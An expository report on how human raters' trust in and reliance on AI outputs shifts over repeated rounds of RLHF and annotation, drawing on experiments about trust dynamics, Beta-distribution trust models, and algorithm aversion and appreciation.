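# How human raters' trust in AI answers changes over repeated rounds of oversight

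## What raters do in a round of oversight, and the two ways they err

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge the systems' outputs, and use those judgments to train the next version. This report calls these people raters, though the literature also calls them annotators, labellers or evaluators. A rater might decide whether a chatbot's answer is acceptable, pick the better of two answers, or correct a label that a model has proposed for a photograph. Raters sometimes accept wrong answers and sometimes reject correct ones. Psychologists and computer scientists have measured both errors many times, often in a single session with a system that stays the same. In a training pipeline, the system changes, partly in response to what raters approved earlier, and the balance between the two errors may change with it.

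### One round

A large language model first learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents. Raters' judgments of its outputs enter at the next stage, post-training, when developers refine the model for use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for example, lists human-preference data among the model's post-training material. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of reinforcement learning used in post-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers reward outputs that match people's preferences and penalise outputs that do not. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can often check the answer, so raters matter most for tasks that have no such check.

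*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks the simplest form of RLHF into four steps. Raters rank several possible outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several raters have judged the same output, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority. The developer then uses the results to train a reward model, a second model that scores any output by estimating how raters would have judged it. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Some related methods, such as direct preference optimization, train on the rankings without a separate reward model, but raters do the same work.

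One pass through this loop is a round. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in a commercial product in unusual detail. Between January 2024 and September 2025, Meta built 15 versions of a model that plays user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After releasing each version, the team gathered conversations with it, filtered them for privacy and safety, thinned out near-duplicates and sent a sample to trained annotators. It fitted reward models to the annotators' preferences, used those to train new candidate models, tested the candidates and released the best one. A rater in the tenth round of such a loop judges a different model from the one judged in the first. The task may also change, as it did at Meta, where the team kept revising its questions to annotators as new features and failures appeared.

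In other pipelines, the raters' work goes into a corrected dataset. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a model that outlines every instance of a named thing in an image, such as every striped cat. One model proposes short phrases for an image, and another draws an outline, or mask, around each object that fits the phrase. Annotators accept or reject the masks, then check whether any object is missing. Images with missing objects go to people who add, remove or edit masks by hand. In the first phase, people did all the checking, on 4.3 million image-phrase pairs. The team trained SAM 3 on these data, then used it to propose the masks for the second phase. They retrained it six times in that phase and seven times in the third.

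The SAM 3 team also used the annotators' accept and reject decisions to train automatic verifiers, which took over much of the checking and left people with the hardest cases. This uses expensive labour well, but it means a rater's cases can get harder while the model gets better.

### Three rating formats

In the accept-or-reject format, the rater sees one output and decides whether it passes. The mask check in SAM 3 works this way. Meta's annotators did nearly the same thing throughout when they judged whether a reply was a false refusal, meaning that the model had turned down a request it should have met.

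Raters who compare two outputs say which is better, but they don't have to say whether either is good. If both are wrong, the rater still has to choose one, and the developer's data then record a winner with no sign that it contains an error. In one of its workflows, Meta's team let annotators avoid this by tagging replies that violated the character's description and writing a better reply when both candidates failed.

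The remaining format is correction, in which the rater starts from a label or answer that a model has proposed and fixes whatever is wrong with it. Leaving the proposal unchanged counts as accepting it, so accepting takes no effort, while rejecting requires the rater to produce a replacement.

### The two error rates

An output is either correct or wrong, and a rater either accepts or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes.

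| | Rater accepts | Rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | Right decision | Under-acceptance |
| **Output is wrong** | Over-acceptance | Right decision |

The over-acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accept, and the under-acceptance rate is the share of correct answers that they reject. If the over-acceptance rate is 40%, raters accept four in ten wrong answers, but we can't tell from that rate alone what share of the accepted answers are wrong. Research on AI advice uses the terms overreliance and underreliance for these mistakes, as *The Decision to Verify* (2026) does in a study of people who search for information with chatbots.

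The two rates in the table apply only to outputs that can be correct by some standard outside the rater's own taste, such as factual answers, code and image labels. Raters also judge outputs that have no such standard. Coyne points out that raters asked whether a statement is true are being asked for evidence about a fact, but raters asked which output they prefer may not be asked for evidence about anything. Someone who prefers the livelier of two fictional characters, for example, has made no error.

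Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct. A rater rejects 5% of the correct answers and accepts 40% of the wrong ones. The rater therefore accepts 855 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, for an acceptance rate of 89.5%. If the next model is correct 98% of the time and the rater's two error rates stay the same, the acceptance rate rises to 93.9%. An observer who saw only the acceptance rate might wrongly conclude that the rater had become more trusting.

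A change in the rater can also produce the same figure. In the last column below, the model has not improved, but the rater has become more lenient, rejecting only 2% of the correct answers and accepting 57% of the wrong ones.

| Outcome per 1,000 answers | Model 90% correct | Model 98% correct, same rater | Model 90% correct, more lenient rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 855 | 931 | 882 |
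| Correct, rejected | 45 | 49 | 18 |
| Wrong, accepted | 40 | 8 | 57 |
| Wrong, rejected | 60 | 12 | 43 |
| **Accepted in total** | **895** | **939** | **939** |

The last column shows trust drift, a change over time in how readily a rater accepts outputs of the same quality and difficulty. The middle column shows no drift. The number of wrong answers that enter the next model's training data as approved is 8 in one case and 57 in the other.

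In the middle column, 45 of the rater's 105 rejections fell on correct answers with the older model. With the better model, 49 of 61 did, or about four in five, although the rater was as careful as before. Counts and rates can change in different directions, so anyone who claims that one kind of error is growing has to say which they mean.

### Trust and reliance

Researchers usually distinguish trusting an answer from accepting it, though in ordinary speech the two mean the same thing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure trust and reliance, treats trust as a person's subjective perception of a system, and reliance as accepting or rejecting its outputs case by case. For a rater, trust is the belief that the system's next output will be right, and reliance is accepting an output, with or without checking it. Trust drift, despite its name, concerns reliance.

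An experiment at NASA shows that people can trust a model less yet rely on it about as much. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 scientists and engineers to edit two short drafts that a language model had written about papers on Mars exploration. Participants edited one draft using an ordinary interface with links to the source text, and the other using an interface that split the model's answers into separate claims and showed which ones the papers did not support. After each task, they rated their trust in the model from 1 to 7. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft survived the editing, from 0 for a complete rewrite to 1 for an untouched text. Trust was lower with the claim-by-claim interface (3.68 against 4.22), but reliance was almost the same (0.75 against 0.73), a difference well within chance.

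More than half the participants mentioned the time limit of about twenty minutes a task. One did not believe everything the tool produced was accurate but thought it was close enough for the job. The finding is limited by the small sample, and the researchers had to discard data from 12 other people. An unedited draft also doesn't prove that nobody checked it, since one participant questioned the model to test its answers and then changed nothing.

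Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a similar gap with a task closer to rating. Students discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot which, for one group, argued for the wrong answer in four conversations in a row. The students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In a fifth conversation, 61% of that group still chose the chatbot's answer, yet they rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at an average of only 2.5 out of 7. The fifth question was one on which the student had felt especially unsure, and the researchers estimated that around 40% of participants would have switched by chance. The chatbot's influence was therefore smaller than 61% suggests, though still larger than one would expect from the ratings.

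Trust is still somewhat related to behaviour. In *PaperTrail*, people who trusted the model more also edited less when they used the ordinary interface. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation (r = 0.425) between trust ratings and following an AI's advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Trust may be even less closely related to checking. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 chatbot users, most of them daily users, and found no detectable link between how much they trusted the answers and how often they said they double-checked them, though the survey used a single question for each. A developer can therefore learn something about raters' reliance by asking how far they trust a model, but not enough to estimate either error rate.

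### Sensitivity and criterion

The two error rates depend on the rater's sensitivity and criterion, which signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, treats separately. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a rater tells wrong outputs from correct ones, regardless of how lenient the rater is. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence of an error the rater needs before rejecting an output. A rater who starts to need more evidence will reject fewer correct outputs but accept more wrong ones. If a rater loses sensitivity, at least one of the two error rates must rise.

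The lenient rater in the table has almost the same sensitivity as the original one but a different criterion. The original rater makes 915 right decisions in 1,000 and the lenient one 925, so a manager who tracked overall accuracy would see a slight improvement while 17 more wrong answers went into training. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues more generally that accuracy and agreement with the AI, the usual measures in this field, do not reveal shifts in the evidence threshold.

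Data on real decisions suggest that people can be weak on both counts. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgments in tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When the AI contradicted a person's first opinion, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. The small gap reflects poor sensitivity, and the low percentages reflect a general reluctance to take advice. (A "hit" in this analysis means accepting correct advice, whereas for a rater it means catching an error.) These people had already formed their own view, which raters often have not, and the percentages cover only cases of disagreement.

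Berger and colleagues also show that the best criterion depends on how accurate the AI is. When the task was to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so people would have done better by accepting more of the AI's answers. Some leniency towards an improving model may therefore be sensible, even though it raises the over-acceptance rate. Leniency is riskier when the ratings are used as training data, because a wrong answer that a rater accepts can shape the next model.

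As a model's answers improve from round to round, a rater's errors could grow because of the rater's own tendencies or because of changes in the answers. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a machine's judgment even when it is better than the human alternative, would raise under-acceptance. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and neglect evidence against it, would raise over-acceptance. But a better model may also make fewer obvious mistakes and leave mainly those that are hard to see. Over-acceptance would then rise even if the rater stayed just as strict. Telling the rater to be stricter would mostly make them reject more good answers, since they still could not see what was wrong with the bad ones.

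## How trust moves after each success or failure a rater sees

A rater who judges hundreds of outputs from one system sees many successes and failures, and the rater's trust rises and falls with them. Researchers began measuring these changes decades before language models, in people who operated automated equipment. Their experiments show how much a single success or failure changes trust, and a simple formula adds up those changes to predict where trust will settle. Both assume that people find out each time whether the machine was right, which most raters never do.

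### What one success or failure does

In 1992 Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which could work automatically or by hand. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental ones over three days, and rated their trust after each on a ten-point scale. A pump failed on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

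Lee and Moray then fitted an equation in which trust after one trial depended on the previous trial's trust, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. Because trust carries over between trials, a fault can lower it for some time. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation on four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, found that the effects of a fault spread over several trials. Trust was also closely related to operators' use of the automatic controllers. An equation combining trust with operators' confidence in their own manual control accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in that use. This is far more than the chatbot studies in the previous section found, though Lee's equation also allowed for each person's general bias for or against automation.

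Two faults in 50 trials are too few to show how people weigh different kinds of failure. Yang and colleagues showed 75 adults more faults. Each participant looked at 150 pictures and then, in 40 trials, said which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial, they chose a picture, saw an automated aid's suggestion, chose again and learned whether their final choice was right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and participants knew only that it was imperfect.

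The table shows the average change in trust after each combination of events, leaving out two that almost never occurred.

| First choice | Aid's suggestion | Final choice | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

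These changes are small in points but consistent across people. Cohen's d, here the average change divided by its standard deviation across participants, ranged from 0.85 to 1.48, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. Failures changed trust more than successes did. When both of the participant's choices were wrong, a wrong suggestion lowered trust by 4.2 points and a right one raised it by 1.6 (d = 0.66 for the difference). When both choices were right, trust fell by 3.7 points after a wrong suggestion and rose by 1.2 after a right one (d = 0.62). This asymmetry may contribute to the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues demonstrated in 2015, when people avoided an algorithm after seeing it err.

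The experiment also showed outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. Participants who had chosen correctly and then received a wrong suggestion lost 3.7 points of trust if they kept their answer, but 5.0 if they switched and got the trial wrong (d = 0.36), even though the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. Right suggestions produced no clear outcome bias, as the difference between the changes in trust (1.9 and 1.6 points) could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues suspect that people protect their self-esteem by giving the aid too little credit when it corrects their mistakes.

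In a contrast effect, people judge one thing by comparing it with another, in this case the aid with themselves. A right suggestion raised trust by 1.9 points when the participant had first chosen wrongly, but by only 1.2 when they had first chosen correctly (d = 0.53). A wrong suggestion seemed to lower trust more when the participant had first chosen correctly (5.0 points against 4.2), but that difference could be chance (p = 0.07).

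Outcome bias means that a rater who catches an error loses relatively little trust, because the outcome is still good. Trust falls most when a rater accepts a wrong answer against their own better judgment and later discovers the mistake. At least 63 of the 75 participants had this experience, and they discovered the mistake within seconds. Raters seldom find out that an answer they approved was wrong, so they are least likely to learn of the failures that would lower their trust most.

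### Where trust settles

By the last trial, average trust was 56.6 with the aid that was right 70% of the time, 73.8 with the 80% aid and 81.6 with the 90% aid. The amount that trust shifted after each success or failure did not depend on the aid's reliability. Final trust differed between the groups because the effects of failures accumulated, and less reliable aids failed more often.

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned this adding-up into a formula. They treat a person's trust as a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive quantities, α and β. One can think of α as a running total of good experience and β as a running total of bad. The predicted level of trust is the average of the distribution:

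trust = α / (α + β)

α grows by w_s after each success, and β grows by w_f after each failure. A person is therefore described by these two weights and the starting values of α and β, which reflect their attitude before they have seen anything. For most people in Guo and Yang's data, w_f was larger than w_s.

Suppose someone starts with α = 100 and β = 50, which gives a trust of 0.67, and that w_s = 20 and w_f = 50. (The weights come from an illustration by Guo and Yang, and the starting values are invented.) If the first output is a success, trust rises to 120/170, or 0.71. If it is a failure, trust falls to 100/200, or 0.50. After 90 successes and 10 failures, α is 1,900, β is 550 and trust is 0.78. Each outcome changes trust less as experience accumulates, so one more failure would now lower it by less than 0.02, compared with 0.17 at the start.

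In the long run the starting values stop mattering. If the system is right with probability r, then after n outputs α is roughly n·r·w_s and β is roughly n·(1 − r)·w_f. The n cancels, which leaves

long-run trust = r·w_s / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f)

For r = 0.9 and the weights above, trust settles at 18 / (18 + 5), or about 0.78. This is below the system's reliability because each failure counts two and a half times as much as a success. With equal weights, trust would settle at 0.9.

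Guo and Yang tested the formula on 39 people who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance task, steering four drones while looking for threats with the help of an imperfect detector. They predicted each person's trust by combining patterns from the other 38 with that person's own ratings on the first ten trials and every tenth trial afterwards. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an equation based on Lee and Moray's and 0.139 for Optimo, another existing method. The comparison may somewhat favour the new formula, because Guo and Yang removed behavioural data from the other two methods so that all three would use the same inputs.

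The formula did not fit everyone, and Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust with the evidence and then settled, as the formula predicts. "Oscillators" reported trust that kept swinging widely. "Disbelievers" reported very low trust throughout, however well the drones performed. A team's average trust can therefore hide a few raters who distrust every version of a model.

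The weights of 20 and 50 may also exaggerate the asymmetry. In Yang and colleagues' picture experiment, average trust also ended below the aid's reliability in all three groups. If trust had settled by the fortieth trial, those final ratings imply that a failure weighed between 1.4 and 2 times as much as a success. Any comparison of trust with reliability is approximate, however, because a person who marks 80 on a line that ends in "I trust it completely" may not mean that the aid has an 80% chance of being right.

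### Failures the rater does not notice

Guo and Yang assume that people learn immediately whether each output was right. This report extends their formula to raters who have only their own judgment to go by. Such a rater experiences an unnoticed failure as a success, so that failure should add w_s to α rather than w_f to β.

If the rater notices only a share q of the failures, the share of outputs that register as failures falls from 1 − r to q·(1 − r). For the same system with r = 0.9, a rater who notices 20% of the failures counts 2% of the outputs as failures and 98% as successes, so trust settles at 19.6 / (19.6 + 1), or about 0.95. That is above the system's reliability, even though the rater still weighs each noticed failure more heavily than a success.

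Trust exceeds reliability whenever q is below w_s / (r·w_f + (1 − r)·w_s). With these numbers the threshold is 20/47, or about 43%. It depends more on the weights than on the quality of the system, and falls only to about 40% for a system that is right 98% of the time. If a failure weighs only twice as much as a success, trust is too high whenever the rater misses about half the failures or more.

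Raters also reject correct answers, and a rater who gets no feedback will see each of those rejections as a system failure. The last column below adds a 5% under-acceptance rate, as in the previous section's example.

| Share of failures noticed | Long-run trust, no correct answers rejected | Long-run trust, 5% of correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.86 | 0.77 |
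| 40% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Even with this modest rate of false rejections, trust never rises above the system's reliability of 0.9, so unnoticed failures lead to excessive trust only when raters seldom reject good answers. In both columns, though, trust rises as the rater notices fewer failures. If a model's mistakes become harder to see over successive rounds, raters will likely come to trust it more even if it makes just as many.

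A rater's trust also rises when the rater becomes more lenient. In this extension, trust depends only on the share of outputs that the rater accepts, because every acceptance counts as a success. The extra acceptances that result from leniency therefore seem to justify it. In the previous section's example, the acceptance rate rose from 89.5% to 93.9% whether the model improved or the rater grew more lenient, so long-run trust would rise from 0.77 to 0.86 in either case.

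There is good experimental evidence that people who get no feedback judge a model's answers against their own opinions. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked 301 people to predict whether participants in speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Each person received predictions from one of three models. All three models were right on 14 of the first 20 cases, but by design one agreed with the majority of people on 40% of those cases, one on 70% and one on 100%. People tend to feel sure of their answers on these cases, and nobody learned which predictions were correct.

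In the next ten cases, all three models gave identical advice. When the advice contradicted their first answer, people whose model had agreed with them most switched to it more often than people whose model had agreed with them least (d = 0.49), whether the advice was right or wrong. They also thought their model was more accurate. When Lu and Yin repeated the experiment with 466 people and told them the model's overall accuracy after the first 20 cases, earlier agreement no longer had a clear effect on reliance. A developer who measures a model's error rate could tell raters that rate at the start of each round.

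Jones and colleagues found a similar dependence on feedback in conversations with a chatbot. Among students who saw the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that was always right persuaded 80% of those it disagreed with in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. A chatbot that was always wrong persuaded 56% in the first and 35% in the fourth. Across the experiments, people with feedback followed the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. (The 61% in the previous section was for questions on which students had felt especially unsure.) Without feedback, they followed the helpful one 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, a pair of results the researchers regard as equally persuasive, and four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the chatbot's influence.

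People sometimes discover an AI's errors long after accepting its answers. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by language models. Of those who used such models, 68% had noticed hallucinations and 14% were unsure whether they had met any. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight fall and 31% a large one. Some people apparently lost trust during the survey, when an example made them doubt answers they had accepted long before. Because the survey was conducted only once, it relied on people's memories of how their trust had changed. Still, the results suggest that showing raters a few errors they missed could quickly undo trust built on unnoticed failures.

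### When the system changes

The long-run formula also assumes constant reliability, but developers retrain a model to change its reliability. Researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada have tested how trust changes when reliability does. Participants judged whether an image contained more orange or more blue, with the colors split 51 to 49, and received suggestions from an automated aid. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other.

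Trust did not rise in any group whose aid started out 50% reliable, even as the aid improved. In the first of two experiments in Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues' *Trust with Increasing and Decreasing Reliability* (2024), participants received no feedback, and trust fell in both groups. In the second, trust rose in a group whose aid improved from 70% to 100%. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, also gave no feedback, but had people answer both before and after seeing the aid's suggestion. Trust stayed flat, but participants switched to the aid's answer more often as the aid improved and less often as it got worse, although neither trend was statistically significant by itself.

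Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave 80 people the correct answer after every trial, but their trust still did not follow the aid's reliability. People who had started with a reliable aid trusted it more throughout, even after its accuracy had fallen to chance.

This result is hard to reconcile with the Beta model. Over the whole experiment, both groups saw the same 225 successes and 75 failures in opposite orders. The formula adds up successes and failures regardless of order, so both groups should have finished with the same trust. With the weights and starting values used earlier, one group's trust should have fallen from 0.96 after the first 50 trials to 0.55, and the other's should have risen from 0.32 to 0.55. Early experience evidently counted for more than the formula allows. The task was artificial, though, and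 a rater who knows that the model is new may be more willing to reset their trust than someone whose aid changes without notice.

If early experience does carry over between rounds, it could lead raters to trust a model too little or too much. A rater who first saw a poor version of a model might keep rejecting good answers after it improves. One who started with easy, mostly correct outputs might stay too trusting when the cases get harder, as they did in the SAM 3 pipeline. Holland and Neyedli's data contain a hint of the second problem. Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the aid's reliability in both groups, but more steeply among those who had started with the reliable aid, which suggests that they relied on it more than the other group did as it got worse.

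A long clean record does not always protect trust from a later failure, although under the Beta model it should. In *The Development of Overtrust* (2021), participants on a simulated 28-day jungle trip relied on a robot to feed a pet. Average trust on a ten-point scale rose from 5.0 to 7.2 after a week without faults, then more slowly to 7.5 and 7.8. When the robot malfunctioned in the fourth week, trust fell to 3.4, well below its starting level. The model gives every failure the same weight, but people may not weigh a robot's failure to feed an animal the same as a wrong guess about a picture.

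Raters often wait between rounds, and their trust may also change during these breaks. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026) followed people through five drives with a partially automated car. Average trust rose during most drives and declined between them, especially early on. It fell during the fifth drive, when the system failed. These changes were small, and the second of the two studies had only 23 participants.

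### Repeated use of language models

Studies of language models over repeated use mostly show trust rising. *Authorship Drift* (2026) tracked 302 people as they wrote with a model's help and found that trust rose by an average of 0.111 points per turn on a seven-point scale. Most of the increase came from people who started with little trust, while those who started with high trust kept it. Participants' belief in their own ability fell by 0.115 points per turn. Given the contrast effect, trust should rise further as people lose confidence in their own ability, but the data do not show that one change caused the other.

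In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, participants in every experimental condition found the chatbot more competent and more useful with each session. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), where people planned data tasks with a language model, trust rose from 3.6 to 5.5 out of 7. These figures overstate the change, because the first rating was of language models in general and the second was of the tool participants had just used. Participants also checked less in the second half of the session, so they had fewer chances to notice a failure as their trust grew.

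Programmers are a partial exception. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) surveyed students who used GitHub Copilot, a tool that writes code. After their first use, trust had risen for 49% and fallen for 17%. After extended use, it had risen for 39% and fallen for 37%. Errors can be easier to notice in code than in an essay, because a faulty program often crashes or returns the wrong result. That could explain why trust had fallen for many more students after extended use, although the study did not compare code with other tasks.

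The average can also hide changes in what people trust a system to do. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) found that people rated AI as increasingly reliable over three waves of surveys, while their views on data safety and on ethical use changed separately. A rater might come to trust a model's grammar but not its citations, and a single trust rating would not show the difference.

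None of these language-model studies measured how the share of wrong answers people accept changes as one model replaces another. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most research on AI-assisted decisions does not extend beyond a single session. One exception de Jong describes is a 2025 field study by Kahr and colleagues, in which logistics professionals who worked with an AI planning system came to trust it over time although they knew it made mistakes.

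## Why people reject machine answers that are right

Trust in a language model tends to grow with use, but people sometimes reject a machine's judgment even when it is better than their own. This tendency is called algorithm aversion. In the best-known experiments on it, people chose whether to stake money on a statistical model's forecasts, and did not rate answers. Their choice depended heavily on whether they had seen the model make mistakes.

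### Seeing a model make mistakes

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Algorithm Aversion*, reported five studies in which people chose between a model's forecasts and a person's. In three of them, participants used application files to predict how well business students had done. In Studies 3a and 3b, they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. The researchers varied what participants saw beforehand:

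- **Control:** no practice round.
- **Human:** a person's forecasts, followed by the true results.
- **Model:** the model's forecasts, followed by the true results.
- **Model-and-human:** both sets of forecasts, followed by the true results.

Participants then chose whose forecasts would determine their bonus. The human forecaster was the participant in every study except Study 4, where it was a participant from Study 1.

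The model was more accurate in all five studies, but people who had seen both sets of forecasts chose it less often than people who had not seen it perform. The last column below shows the size of that difference, estimated from the published test statistics.

| Study | Participants | Forecast | Person's average error | Model's average error | Drop in share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
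| 1 | 361 | Student's percentile | 26.6 | 22.1 | About 40 points |
| 2 | 206 | Student's percentile | 28.6 | 22.6 | No comparison group |
| 3a | 410 | State's rank | 8.9 | 4.5 | About 13 points |
| 3b | 1,036 | State's rank | 8.3 | 4.3 | About 15 points |
| 4 | 354 | Student's percentile | 26.6 | 22.0 | About 23 points |

Of the people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. These people also chose the model less often than people who had not seen it perform, although in Study 3a that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). *Replication report resources*, a set of teaching notes, describes Jung and Seiter's 2021 replication of Study 3b, which found an effect of similar size.

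Dietvorst and colleagues propose that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. In Study 1, average confidence in the forecasting model was 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's forecasts. Confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four studies that had a comparison group. Seeing the human forecaster perform lowered confidence in the human in only one of those studies, although the human made larger errors.

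Some of that lost confidence was realistic. In Study 3b, the control group expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but the true figure was 6. They expected to get about 17 right themselves, but the true figure was about 2. People who had seen the model perform expected 15 from it, and people who had seen their own results expected 8 from themselves, so both estimates were about half the control group's. Differences in confidence also don't fully explain why people rejected the model, because most people who were equally confident in both still chose the human forecasts.

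Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes a rival explanation from later work by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti. People may accept a human forecaster's more variable accuracy because they want a better chance of a very accurate forecast. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the 2015 data, in which participants in every condition thought the model was more likely than the human to be exactly right.

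People's confidence in their own judgment also affects whether they use a model. In Study 2, some participants earned a bonus for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easier target than the others had. They were more confident in their own forecasts than the other participants were (3.20 against 2.67), similarly confident in the model, and less likely to choose it. Raters may therefore be quickest to overrule a model on tasks that feel easy to them.

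Raters differ from these participants in two ways. Participants had to decide whether to use the algorithm before seeing the forecasts that would count, whereas raters read each answer and can reject one without giving up on the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after every practice forecast, but raters usually know only about the errors they catch. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be more willing to use an algorithm when they haven't seen it err or when its predictions are nearly perfect. If so, aversion should be strongest in early rounds, when mistakes are common and obvious, and should fade as the model improves. It could last longer if first impressions persist, as they did in the experiments on changing reliability.

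### Letting people adjust the answer

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. The researchers asked 288 people to predict high-school students' percentiles on a maths test and told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% of those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged chose it, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

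The size of the permitted change hardly affected how many people chose the model. In another study, with 816 people, 71% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2, compared with 47% when they could not change the forecasts. On average, people who chose the model used only part of their allowance, moving its forecasts by 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 percentiles respectively.

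In both studies, people who could adjust the model's forecasts made more accurate forecasts, because more of them used the model. But Dietvorst and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people's adjustments made algorithmic forecasts worse. When they repeated the experiment with the airline task, people who could change ten forecasts by any amount were no more accurate overall than people who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all. Tightly limiting the size of each change worked better than limiting the number of changes.

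In one study, people used a forecasting model and then chose whether to use it again. Those who had been able to adjust its forecasts were more satisfied, kept more confidence in the model after it made mistakes, and were more willing to use it again.

Raters who correct labels that a model has proposed already have this kind of control, so they probably reject the model's work outright less often than raters who can only accept or reject it. But they may also make small changes to labels that were already right.

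### When people prefer the machine

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite of aversion. They had people make an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise. The advice was the same for everyone, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. They measured its influence as

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

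If someone guesses that a man weighs 140 pounds, is then advised that he weighs 163, and settles on 150, they have moved 10 of the 23 pounds toward the advice, which means they gave it a weight of 43%. Ignoring the advice gives 0% and adopting it fully gives 100%.

| Task | Weight on advice from people | Weight on advice from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight, from a photograph | 30% | 45% |
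| A song's place in the charts | 21% | 37% |
| How much one person would like another as a date | 26% | 38% |

Logg and colleagues described the dating experiment to 119 researchers, most of whom studied judgment and decision-making. On average, the researchers predicted that people would give the algorithm less weight.

The two sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues did not show participants how accurate the algorithm was. They point out that people in the 2015 studies who had not seen the model perform also preferred it or were evenly split.

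People are also more likely to reject an algorithm when the alternative is their own judgment rather than someone else's. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues reused the airline task and asked 403 people to choose before seeing any forecasts. The algorithm was chosen by 88% of those who could otherwise use another participant's estimate, but by only 66% of those who could use their own. Both groups had about the same confidence in the algorithm, so the difference seems to come from people's confidence in themselves. In the follow-up by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants on the airline task knew the model's average error, and only 47% chose it over themselves when they could not adjust it. The comparison is rough, because the payments and the number of forecasts differed, but it suggests that telling raters a model's error rate at the start of each round might make them less willing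 to rely on it.

Logg and colleagues found that experts relied less on advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from people. The study compared 301 online workers with 70 US national security professionals on four questions, including whether Britain would begin leaving the European Union by a given date. The online workers gave more weight to the algorithm than to people. The professionals gave little weight to either, so their forecasts were less accurate than the online workers' when the advice came from an algorithm. A developer that hires specialists to catch subtle errors may also get raters who are slow to accept that the model is right, although forecasting world events is unlike checking an answer in one's own field.

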